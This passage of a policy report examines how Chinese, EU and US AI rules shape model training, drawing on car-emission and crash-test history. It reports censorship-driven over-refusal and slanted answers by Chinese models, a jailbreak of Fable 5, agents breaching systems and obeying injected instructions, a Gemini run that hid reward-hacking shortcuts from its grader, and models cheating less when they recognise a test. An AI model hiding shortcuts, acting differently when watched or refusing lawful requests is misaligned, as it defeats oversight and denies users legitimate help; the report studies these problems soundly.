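The CAC's account of a 2025 campaign, which Pan and Xu quote, includes both kinds of response. BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and set stricter rules for collecting web pages. 360 and DeepInsight improved the models they use to block political and pornographic content. The regulator had an interest in reporting success, but its account directly links enforcement to BaiChuan's choice of data.

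### How Chinese models answer political questions

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five non-Chinese models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually 100 times each. They took the questions from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The non-Chinese models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

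The rate of completely wrong answers ranged from 8% to 22% for the Chinese models and from 6% to 10% for the others. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist. Such errors can also occur because a model lacks the relevant information, so they are weaker evidence of censorship than refusals are.

Liu and colleagues got a sharper result by changing only the place names in each request. Four Chinese models refused 86% of English requests for help with lawful political activity in China, but only 24% of the same requests about a foreign country and 28.5% about a fictional one. Kimi, for example, helped organise a petition in a Canadian city but refused to for Chinese cities. The models also refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, compared with 24% of requests to express support. This fits earlier research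 finding that Chinese censors worry more about organised action than about opinions.

American models showed a smaller version of the same pattern, refusing 23% of requests about China and none about the foreign country. Chinese regulation is therefore probably not the only reason models treat Chinese politics differently.

Models' answers also depend on the language of the question. Pan and Xu found more refusals in Chinese than in English for every group of models, though the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. CAISI, the American testing centre, found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when tested in Chinese and 7% in English. In Liu and colleagues' tests, 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English avoided the request without refusing it, for example by sending the user to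 official channels. A count of refusals alone would miss these answers.

Slanted answers can also replace refusals over time. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) put 16 sensitive questions in Chinese to successive versions of Alibaba's Qwen. The September 2024 version refused 6% of them, the April 2025 version refused 25%, and the February 2026 version refused none. Meanwhile, the average slant of the questions' non-refused answers rose from 4.33 to the maximum of 5. The sample is tiny (25% is four refusals), and an AI model judged the slant.

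The launch test gives companies a reason to make this change. A model may refuse at most 5% of a set of questions that includes China's political system and history, and its answers mustn't harm the image of the state. A favourable answer meets both requirements, while each refusal counts towards the limit. But the limit had existed for two years by February 2026, so it can't by itself explain why refusals first rose and then fell.

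### The same model without the app

Anyone can download DeepSeek's R1 model and run it without the company's software. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how filters on DeepSeek's servers interrupt or overwrite answers in the official app on topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. If those filters were the only restriction on R1's answers, the downloaded model would discuss these topics freely.

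In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that DeepSeek's R1 censored and three American models accepted. R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China to 97% of the prompts and refused the rest. The prompts were spread unevenly across topics, so the researchers also generated 2,880 new questions, 30 on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored every question on 66 of those topics. When they translated the original prompts, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi.

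CAISI also ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, without the app's filters. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that V3.1 still repeated misleading party talking points in 12% of Chinese answers and 5% of English ones, compared with 2% to 3% for American models.

Online services add another layer of censorship. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of questions about Taiwan, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned error messages to some sensitive prompts, which suggests that a filter stopped them before they reached the model. The studies of weights and services used different questions, so they don't show how much of an app's censorship comes from the weights and how much from the service, but a large part of R1's censorship is clearly in the weights.

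DeepSeek's V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored 13% of the 10,030 prompts. Some of the difference between the two models arises because the researchers had selected prompts that R1 censored. But R1 also had a high censorship rate on the new questions, so DeepSeek likely added much of this behaviour after pretraining.

Adding the censorship would have taken few training examples. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples and 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then gave censored answers to 95.5% of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and its mathematics and science scores barely fell. It also began to censor other topics related to China. Qwen is a Chinese model, so it may have been easier to train this way than others. For a rule on forbidden topics, post-training can be cheap enough to be a practical alternative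 to a filter, although it is less precise.

### What further training removed

Perplexity, an American AI search company, trained R1 further on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics. The new version kept R1's reasoning ability, and Naseh and colleagues found no censorship in its answers to any of the 10,030 prompts. But its answers weren't always accurate. An AI judge found that one answer wrongly described the activist Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests.

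Censorship also tends to disappear when developers train a different model on a Chinese model's answers, a method called distillation. DeepSeek's six distilled versions of R1 censored at most 0.3% of the prompts. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a similar result from the American company CTGT, which trained a model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The original model denied that there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, but the new one acknowledged the evidence. CTGT tested only one pair of models, on 152 pairs of prompts.

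*Guided Intelligence*, a report from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (MPF), is less optimistic. It found that developers who built on Chinese models consistently struggled to remove the political guidance. Results may differ because some developers make more effort or start from a different model. Perplexity targeted the censored topics with thousands of examples, and distillation starts from another model's weights. A company that adapts a Chinese model for customer service has no reason to do either, so it will probably pass on the political behaviour without noticing.

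### Other explanations

Chinese models might give slanted answers because their training text is slanted, even if their developers did not intend it. A study in *Nature* examined Chinese state media in a public dataset used to train language models, and its findings suggest that the influence may extend to American models (Fortune, 2026). Decades of censorship have also removed much information about protests from the Chinese internet.

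Pan and Xu tested this explanation in two ways. They argue that if source text were the main cause, the language of the question should matter more than the model's origin, but it mattered less. Chinese and foreign models also differed much less on 30 less sensitive questions, so general differences in data or skill can't account for the whole gap. R1's behavior is further evidence, because slanted pretraining text alone would be unlikely to teach a model to skip its usual reasoning and recite a stock answer.

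The effects of company culture and self-censorship are harder to separate from those of the law. Chinese internet companies were removing political content for the government long before 2023, and their staff could have trained chatbots to avoid such content even without a launch test. Self-censorship from fear of the regulator is still an effect of regulation, but the Interim Measures may have added little to it.

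Companies under the same law also made different choices. Reviewers in Frank's study found propaganda in 94% of one Qwen model's Chinese answers but in none of those from Zhipu's GLM-4, which was accurate 88% of the time. In a wider screening of 38 models, only four, including Amazon's Nova, were at least 20 percentage points more restrictive about China than about comparable Western subjects. Evidently, either the rule leaves developers a lot of discretion or the CAC enforces it unevenly.

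Timing provides weak evidence that the Measures themselves had an effect. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in Pan and Xu's study from before August 2023, refused far less than the later ones. But this is a single model with academic origins, and Pan and Xu say their study can't establish cause. Overall, the evidence strongly suggests that Chinese control of political speech has reached the weights of some models. It is unknown how much the launch test contributed beyond the older system of censorship.

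### From forbidden topics to honesty and safe agents

Forbidden topics are an unusually easy target for training because a regulator can list them, a company can write hundreds of questions about them, and an inspector can read the answers. Even so, the Chinese models in Liu and colleagues' study refused too broadly. They refused 42% of requests that only criticised a government, although three of them could tell criticism from attempts to organise people 95% of the time when asked to classify requests.

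Honesty is harder to test, because an inspector has to know whether an answer matches the information the model has. Content rules can even work against honesty. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that R1's written reasoning often mentioned sensitive terms that its final answer left out. A launch test that rewards favourable answers over refusals may teach models to mislead.

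A regulator of agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, would have to judge actions in situations that nobody can list in advance. Under TC260-003, providers should watch for AI that can deceive people, copy itself or write malware, but none of the standard's numerical tests covers these dangers. Chinese models have done poorly in tests of some of these dangers. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. CAISI reports that a newer model, Kimi K3, attempted offensive cyber operations in tests despite its safeguards.

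These results show that training a model to follow strict content rules doesn't make it safe in other respects. They don't show that a launch test for agents would fail, since China's test doesn't include one. Such training may also have side effects. According to Just Security, the security company CrowdStrike found that R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned topics the party considers sensitive.

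## What European and American AI laws have changed so far

China's launch test scores a model's answers. The EU and the American states have mostly written laws that instead require developers to assess dangers, decide whether they are acceptable and report what they did. Such a law affects training only through the developer's own decisions, so we can judge its effect by whether those decisions changed once it applied.

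### How a condition on sale becomes a duty during development

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has this risk. Developers can meet these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice or by another method they can defend. The Code's drafters expected only about 5 to 15 companies to come under its Safety and Security chapter, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's reproduction of the text.

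A company that signs must write a framework for managing systemic risk and confirm it at least two weeks before putting a model on the market. Some duties start much earlier.

| Moment | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Throughout development and use | Run quick tests at "trigger points", defined for example by time, computing power or stage of development |
| After a worrying result | Widen the assessment or carry out a full one |
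| Before going on with development, sale or use | Determine that the systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin (Measure 4.2) |
| Before sale | Complete a full assessment and write a Model Report for the AI Office |
| After sale | Monitor the model and, if it is among the company's most capable, normally update the report every six months |

Suppose a developer sets a trigger point at each doubling of the computing power used in training. At the third one, the partly trained model is so good at hacking that its risk is unacceptable under the company's framework. Measure 4.2 requires the developer to add protections and assess the model again before continuing training, rather than leave the problem until launch.

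But the developer chooses the protections. Measure 5.1 gives eight examples, including filtering the training data, fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and limiting access to vetted users. None of the eight is compulsory, and the developer also writes the criteria for acceptable risk. The developer in the example might satisfy its own framework with an output filter, without changing the training run.

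Developers face more pressure to change how they train a model when they publish its weights. Protections must suit the way the developer distributes the model and withstand attempts to remove them, including by fine-tuning. A filter can't withstand removal once someone has downloaded the model, so the developer has to build the protection into the weights or keep the weights private.

The Model Report could reveal which method a developer used. It must describe the training method and data, the principles the model should follow, the topics it should refuse and the system prompt. It must also compare the model's risks when protections are in place with its risks when its abilities are fully drawn out. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The public gets summaries at most, so the AI Office holds the best evidence on whether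 the Code changes training.

The Code's copyright chapter regulates training data more directly. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories' web crawlers must obey websites' machine-readable opt-outs and skip sites that European authorities list as persistent copyright infringers. These rules can change what a model learns from, but they are meant to protect rights holders and have no obvious effect on how safely a model behaves.

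### Who signed and what the AI Office has done

OpenAI and Anthropic committed to the Code in mid-2025, while Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty, as PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance* reports. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral also signed, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta still has to comply with the Act and must show its compliance in some other way.

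The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to make older ones comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

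So far the AI Office has mainly asked AI companies for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to August 24. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates them to September 1 and counts more than 30 recipients. The requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

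The EU AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer, in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, adds that the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who had warned in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases.

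A request for information doesn't oblige a company to change a model, and four months is too short for enforcement to have influenced many training runs. But developers have known the Code's text since July 2025. If they adjust their training in anticipation of rules, some effect should be visible by now.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2, 2028. The duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

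### New practice or old practice under a new name

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares the Code's measures with the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published between April and September 2025. Most of the methods in Measure 5.1 were already in use or planned. OpenAI had used refusal training, monitoring classifiers and account checks for GPT-5. Meta listed fine-tuning, misuse filters and staged release as options. xAI's framework included safety training, system prompts and filters, but didn't connect them to particular risk thresholds.

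Developers were also already testing models during development. Anthropic's May 2025 policy called for full tests after a fourfold rise in effective computing power (a measure that also counts better algorithms) or after six months of fine-tuning. Google ran early-warning tests, and Meta repeated its evaluations as a model neared the end of training.

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written specifically to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of California's SB 53 and the EU Code. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework, which dates from 2023, "remains the foundation" of its approach.

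| Subject | Practice in 2025 | OpenAI's legal framework of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests during development | Anthropic set triggers by computing power and months of fine-tuning | Quick tests "from time to time", for example when OpenAI releases an updated model |
| Protections | OpenAI combined refusal training, classifiers and account checks for GPT-5 | Measures to suit the model and its release, with detail mainly on monitoring |
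| Manipulation of people | Not among the risks tracked in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A named risk, which OpenAI expects to handle mostly by monitoring after release |
| Reporting | Public system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards | System cards and a Model Report, with a decision every six months on whether to update it |

The entry on manipulation is the best sign that the law changed something. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but the Code requires every signatory to assess the risk of manipulation. A year later, manipulation was in the legal framework, very probably because of the Code, though OpenAI admitted that it was "still in the early stages" of working out how to assess it. But OpenAI thinks that "system level mitigations" such as monitoring suit many of these risks best, so the new duty gave it little reason to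 retrain its models.

OpenAI's trigger points seem looser than those the Code suggests, which are based on computing power and stages of development. OpenAI gives two examples: the release of an updated model and a reason to think a model's risk has changed. Neither would necessarily prompt a test halfway through pretraining. However, the published framework is only a summary, and the version the AI Office receives may be stricter.

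Two months later, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) described the company's compliance largely as a continuation of earlier work. The company said it had tested models, published system cards and brought in outside experts "for years". OpenAI has a motive to say it was always responsible, but the 2025 comparison supports its account on these points.

OpenAI ties its labelling of AI-generated content to European law more closely than any other change. The Act requires providers to put machine-readable marks on such content, and gave those with systems already on the market until December 2, 2026 to comply. OpenAI marks content by attaching information to the file and by hiding a watermark in the content itself. It has been extending these methods from images to audio and plans to cover text, in line with its commitments under a second EU code. Developers can add such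 marks without retraining the main model.

Anthropic's response resembles OpenAI's. The company published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and described much of the content as "an evolution of practices we've followed for years". The nearest equivalents from Google, Meta and xAI are their 2025 frameworks. Google and xAI released theirs in the weeks after the Act's duties began, which is consistent with the law having had an effect. But all five companies had promised such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in 2024, before the Code existed.

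None of these documents identifies a training method that a company adopted because of the Act or SB 53. A company might not publish such a change, since competitors could copy it. But these companies advertise their compliance, so they would have reason to publicize retraining a model to meet European law.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. OpenAI summarises catastrophic risks as events that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the news site TensorFeed, much less than the possible European fine.

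The law sets no standard for how a model must behave, so a company can comply without changing its training, as long as it describes its practices and follows them. Anthropic praised the flexibility the law gives developers to choose their safety measures.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had classed the model as highly capable at hacking. The group argued that OpenAI had not put in place the extra safeguards that its own framework called for to prevent such a model from acting outside human control. OpenAI replied that it had complied, because those safeguards were only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. The two sides argued over the wording of OpenAI's framework because the law contains no technical standard that either could cite.

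A company that can be fined for breaking its own promises has a reason to promise less. OpenAI and Anthropic now each keep a legal framework separate from their voluntary policy, and both explain that the voluntary one may go further. OpenAI's legal framework also uses "may" where a firmer word was possible, such as when it states that the company "may solicit" outside experts' views. Lawyers' caution would explain this, but so would the difficulty of planning for technology that changes every few months.

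SB 53 could still matter without producing any visible change, by keeping companies from quietly dropping their voluntary practices, as Anthropic argued when it endorsed the law. Only a comparison with developers outside the law could reveal that effect. However, SB 53 allows a company to revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons, so the law protects openness about safety practices more than the practices themselves.

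New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI groups it with SB 53 and an Illinois bill, SB 315, as part of a "harmonized" state approach. If that is right, developers will be able to use one set of documents for all three and will have little reason to treat the states differently.

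### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The federal government's intervention in June 2026 was much more forceful than any of these laws. It began on June 2, when President Trump ordered several agencies to design a voluntary testing programme within 60 days. Under his order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their cyber abilities. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

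A legal test based on a model's abilities gives developers little reason to improve its behaviour. A model that can find security flaws may be a covered model even if it reliably refuses to help criminals. To avoid being covered, a developer would have to make the model worse at finding flaws, which takes much of the same skill as ordinary programming.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, before the agencies had finished designing the programme. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on the safeguards. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break them.

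Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On June 12, the government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

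Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, arguing that the method was narrow and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It later reported that, in its own tests, every model it tried could produce the same exploit code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Researchers from CAISI examined the safeguards before and after the fix and, according to Anthropic, found both versions extraordinarily strong.

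On June 26 the Commerce Department let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. Its letter cited "appropriate safeguards", according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one technical fix made in between, the new classifier to block Amazon's method. When the classifier blocks a request, the software sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic mentions no change to the underlying model's weights. Fable 5 had some refusal training, but received it before launch.

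The return of Mythos 5 supports the same conclusion. It runs on the same weights as Fable 5 with fewer protections, yet officials allowed its use four days before they cleared Fable 5. They probably would not have done so if they had thought the weights needed repair. Anthropic could have retrained the model without announcing it, but it had good reason to publicise a deeper fix. As far as the public evidence shows, Anthropic retrained only a filter.

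It is less certain that the filter ended the ban, because Miller reports that it was unclear which changes or assurances persuaded officials. The reason for the order is also in dispute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* lists three explanations: the jailbreak, Anthropic's sharing of a powerful model with a South Korean telecommunications company, and Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon over military use. If either of the last two was the cause, the government may have cared more about Anthropic's cooperation than about its software. In Lawfare, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the order a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts".

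Anthropic also made promises that could affect later models. It promised to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale covers how much new ability a method unlocks, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. According to Anthropic, Amazon's method would score low on the first two. A shared scale would give developers a clearer target for jailbreak resistance than they had in June, but they can improve that resistance with classifiers as well as with training.

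The Center for American Progress describes the federal programme as complete, but the administration had not published it by mid-October. Outsiders don't know which models it covers or who has seen it (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, has sued for information (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Developers who haven't seen the requirements can't train a model to meet them. Those who have seen them may be doing so, but nobody outside can check.

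### The EU ban on "nudification" apps

Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate sexually explicit content of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. This newest European prohibition applies to specific outputs, unlike most of the Act's duties for general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus added the ban, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news site Yicai.

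The ban applies to AI systems, which the Act treats as whole products, with the model as one component. If an online image generator reliably blocks these pictures, the product doesn't generate them, even if its model could. So a provider that runs the service itself can probably satisfy the ban with filters alone. The European Parliament's negotiating position of March 2026 supports this reading, since it exempted systems with effective measures to stop users from making such images. Filters wouldn't help an app built only to undress people in photographs, because they would block its only function.

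xAI has already shown how a general service might respond. In January 2026, users of its Grok chatbot produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children. After a public outcry and investigations by several governments, the company restricted the editing of photographs of real people and blocked some requests in places where the images were illegal. Neither step needed new weights.

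Neither a filter nor a retrained model can detect consent, because nothing in a photograph shows whether the person agreed. A provider that wants to be safe therefore has to block nearly all explicit images of real people, including those made with permission.

Training matters more for image models that people download, because the reliable protection there is to remove explicit images from the training data. But a developer that publishes only the weights may not be offering an AI system as the Act defines it. The ban would then apply to whoever builds an app with the model, and the original developer, who is best placed to change the training, would have less legal reason to do so.

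## Do developers build for a rule's aim or for its test? Evidence from cars and AI

Most AI laws are too recent to have influenced many training runs, but car makers have worked under American exhaust limits and crash safety standards for more than fifty years. Outsiders can measure a car's exhaust and count deaths on the road, so they can tell whether engineers improved what legislators cared about or only the test result.

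### Limits that no car on sale could meet

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required a 90% cut in three pollutants from new cars. Equitable Growth (2016) calls the law probably the most famous American example of technology-forcing regulation, which sets a target beyond existing technology and leaves companies to work out how to meet it. EBSCO's *Automakers Introduce the Catalytic Converter* reports that the car industry called the targets technically impossible. The original limits below, in grams per mile, come from *Milestones*, a chronology by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

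| Pollutant | Limit in the 1970 law | Original deadline | What happened | Limit in 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | Applied from 1980 | 0.25 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | Applied from 1981 | 3.4 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | Relaxed to 1.0 from 1981 | 0.4 |

Carmakers got more time, and for over a decade they got a weaker limit on nitrogen oxides. But the engineering changed quickly, and by the 1975 model year most new American cars had a catalytic converter, a chamber in the exhaust where metals such as platinum help turn carbon monoxide and unburned fuel into carbon dioxide and water. Leaded petrol ruins those metals, so refiners also had to supply unleaded fuel. The EPA was phasing out leaded petrol for health reasons as well, and it reports that lead in American air fell by 94% between 1980 and 1999.

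The converter's history suggests that the law caused car makers to adopt it. The engineer Eugene Houdry had built a rudimentary one by the late 1950s, Live Science reports, but car makers didn't install it. The government accused them of conspiring for years to keep such technology off the market, and the case ended in a settlement. They began serious work on a version for mass production only after the 1970 law.

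The first catalytic converters were added to the exhaust, much as a filter is added to an AI model, and the engine could stay largely as it was. Honda instead redesigned how fuel burned inside the engine and met the 1975 limits without a converter. Later converters also break down nitrogen oxides, but they work well only if a computer and an oxygen sensor keep the mix of fuel and air almost exactly right, so other makers had to change how their engines ran. By 1999 cars were 97% cleaner than in 1970, according to Environmental Protection's *Converting the masses* (1999). An add-on can therefore achieve a rule's aim if it keeps working after the sale and users can't easily remove it, as with a filter on a hosted chatbot.

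Federal crash standards, in force since 1968, have a similarly strong record. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) examined their costs and benefits through 2019 for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to Collision Repair Mag, the study found that the standards had prevented more than 860,000 deaths and 49 million injuries, with benefits of $17.3 trillion and costs of about $1 trillion. NHTSA bases its estimates of lives saved on real crashes, so a carmaker can't improve them just by doing well in laboratory tests.

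It is harder to tell how much of this the standards caused. NHTSA also estimates that vehicle safety technology saved 115 lives in 1960, eight years before the first standards, and 27,621 in 2012. Some makers would have added belts and airbags without a law because customers wanted them.

### Strengthening the side that the test hits

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), funded by insurers, has no legal power over car makers, but it publishes crash ratings that buyers consult. In 2012 it introduced the small overlap test, in which the driver's-side quarter of the car's front hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. Such a crash misses a typical car's main front structure. By mid-2016, 13 makers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned the top rating, "good", according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016).

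IIHS then crash-tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good driver's-side ratings. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The crash pushed the RAV4's structure as much as 13 inches further into the cabin than the driver's-side test had, and the door opened. In the Nissan Rogue the difference was 10 inches, and the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off.

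Some difference between the sides is natural, since the parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals also brace the driver's side. But another IIHS experiment shows how much the test mattered. The institute put the RAV4's passenger side through its older moderate overlap test, which involves 40% of the car's width, and the car did well enough for a good rating. Carmakers sell many models worldwide, and countries where drivers sit on the right run that test on the right. Only IIHS routinely ran the small overlap test, and only on the left, and the RAV4 protected its passenger badly in that type of crash.

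Strengthening the driver's side was a real improvement, not cheating. Every car has a driver, and IIHS had encouraged makers to start with that side if it helped them improve more vehicles quickly. But more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014, and a buyer who saw a good rating could easily have assumed that it covered both seats. The weakness wasn't always visible either. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical, yet both did much worse on the passenger's side, probably because their makers had used stronger or thicker material only on the driver's side.

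IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017. None of the midsize cars in an early round had a poor or marginal structure, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017). Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test* reports that five of seven small SUVs earned good ratings in a later round. These were not redesigned versions of the seven SUVs from 2016, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that carmakers extended the protection to the passenger's side once a rating depended on it.

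### Clean in the laboratory, dirty on the road

European limits on carbon dioxide reduced cars' official emissions more than their actual emissions. The EU wanted to cut emissions from passenger cars by 18% under a standard that took full effect in 2015. Reynaert (2021), in *Abatement strategies and the cost of environmental regulation*, found that makers had already cut official emissions by 14% by 2011, when the data end. They did this partly with better technology and partly by gaming the tests, and the standard missed its target. In a summary of the research, Reynaert argues that stronger enforcement would have made cars more expensive but been worth the cost, because actual emissions would have fallen much further.

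Volkswagen went much further than gaming the test and broke the law. From the 2009 model year, it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official laboratory test. The pollution controls worked fully during the test but much less on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2013 while working for a nonprofit, the International Council on Clean Transportation. They used portable instruments to test two Volkswagens and a BMW on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, though both passed in a California state laboratory. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit, so the technology to comply existed.

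After road measurements revealed high emissions, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars in December 2014 for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still emitted too much. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, only after regulators made clear that they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software used in the deception.

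### Training a model to satisfy its grader

An AI developer can end up with a similar gap between test and use without anyone writing software to create it. Reinforcement learning favours answers that a grader, either a person or a program, scores highly. If the grader penalises only the faults it detects, training can reinforce changes that make faults harder to detect as well as changes that make them rarer.

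Suppose a model takes forbidden shortcuts in 200 of 1,000 tasks, and the grader catches 150 of them. After more training, the grader catches only 50. If the grader still catches three-quarters of the shortcuts, the model now takes about 67. But if the model has only become harder to catch, it still takes 200, and the grader misses 150. The grader reports 50 in both cases, so the developer has to check the tasks another way to find out which happened.

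A Google training run went partly wrong in this way. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning a model wrote before answering. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The accompanying safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. If the shortcuts themselves rose by the same proportion, there were later 126 for every 100 at first, and the unmentioned ones grew from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have seen a large improvement while its behaviour got worse.

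In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. The experiment was small and didn't contribute to any model that Google sells, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is. Google presents it as an example of why the company doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A law that limited how often a model's reasoning mentioned deception would push developers towards the training that Google avoids.

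### Models that recognise an evaluation

A test can mislead even if nobody has trained the model on it, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model can consider this and still behave as it would anywhere else, so the figure doesn't measure how much its behaviour in tests differs from its behaviour in ordinary use.

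Anthropic has a measure closer to behaviour. Its investigators use tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where treating a situation as a test affected the model's choice. They found this in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

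*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on whether models cheat less when told they are being tested. In one environment designed to tempt models, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The research took a couple of days, and peralice calls it "very tentative". If the effect is real, an inspector who announced the test would have found only about a fifth of the cheating that Fable 5.2 did without the announcement.

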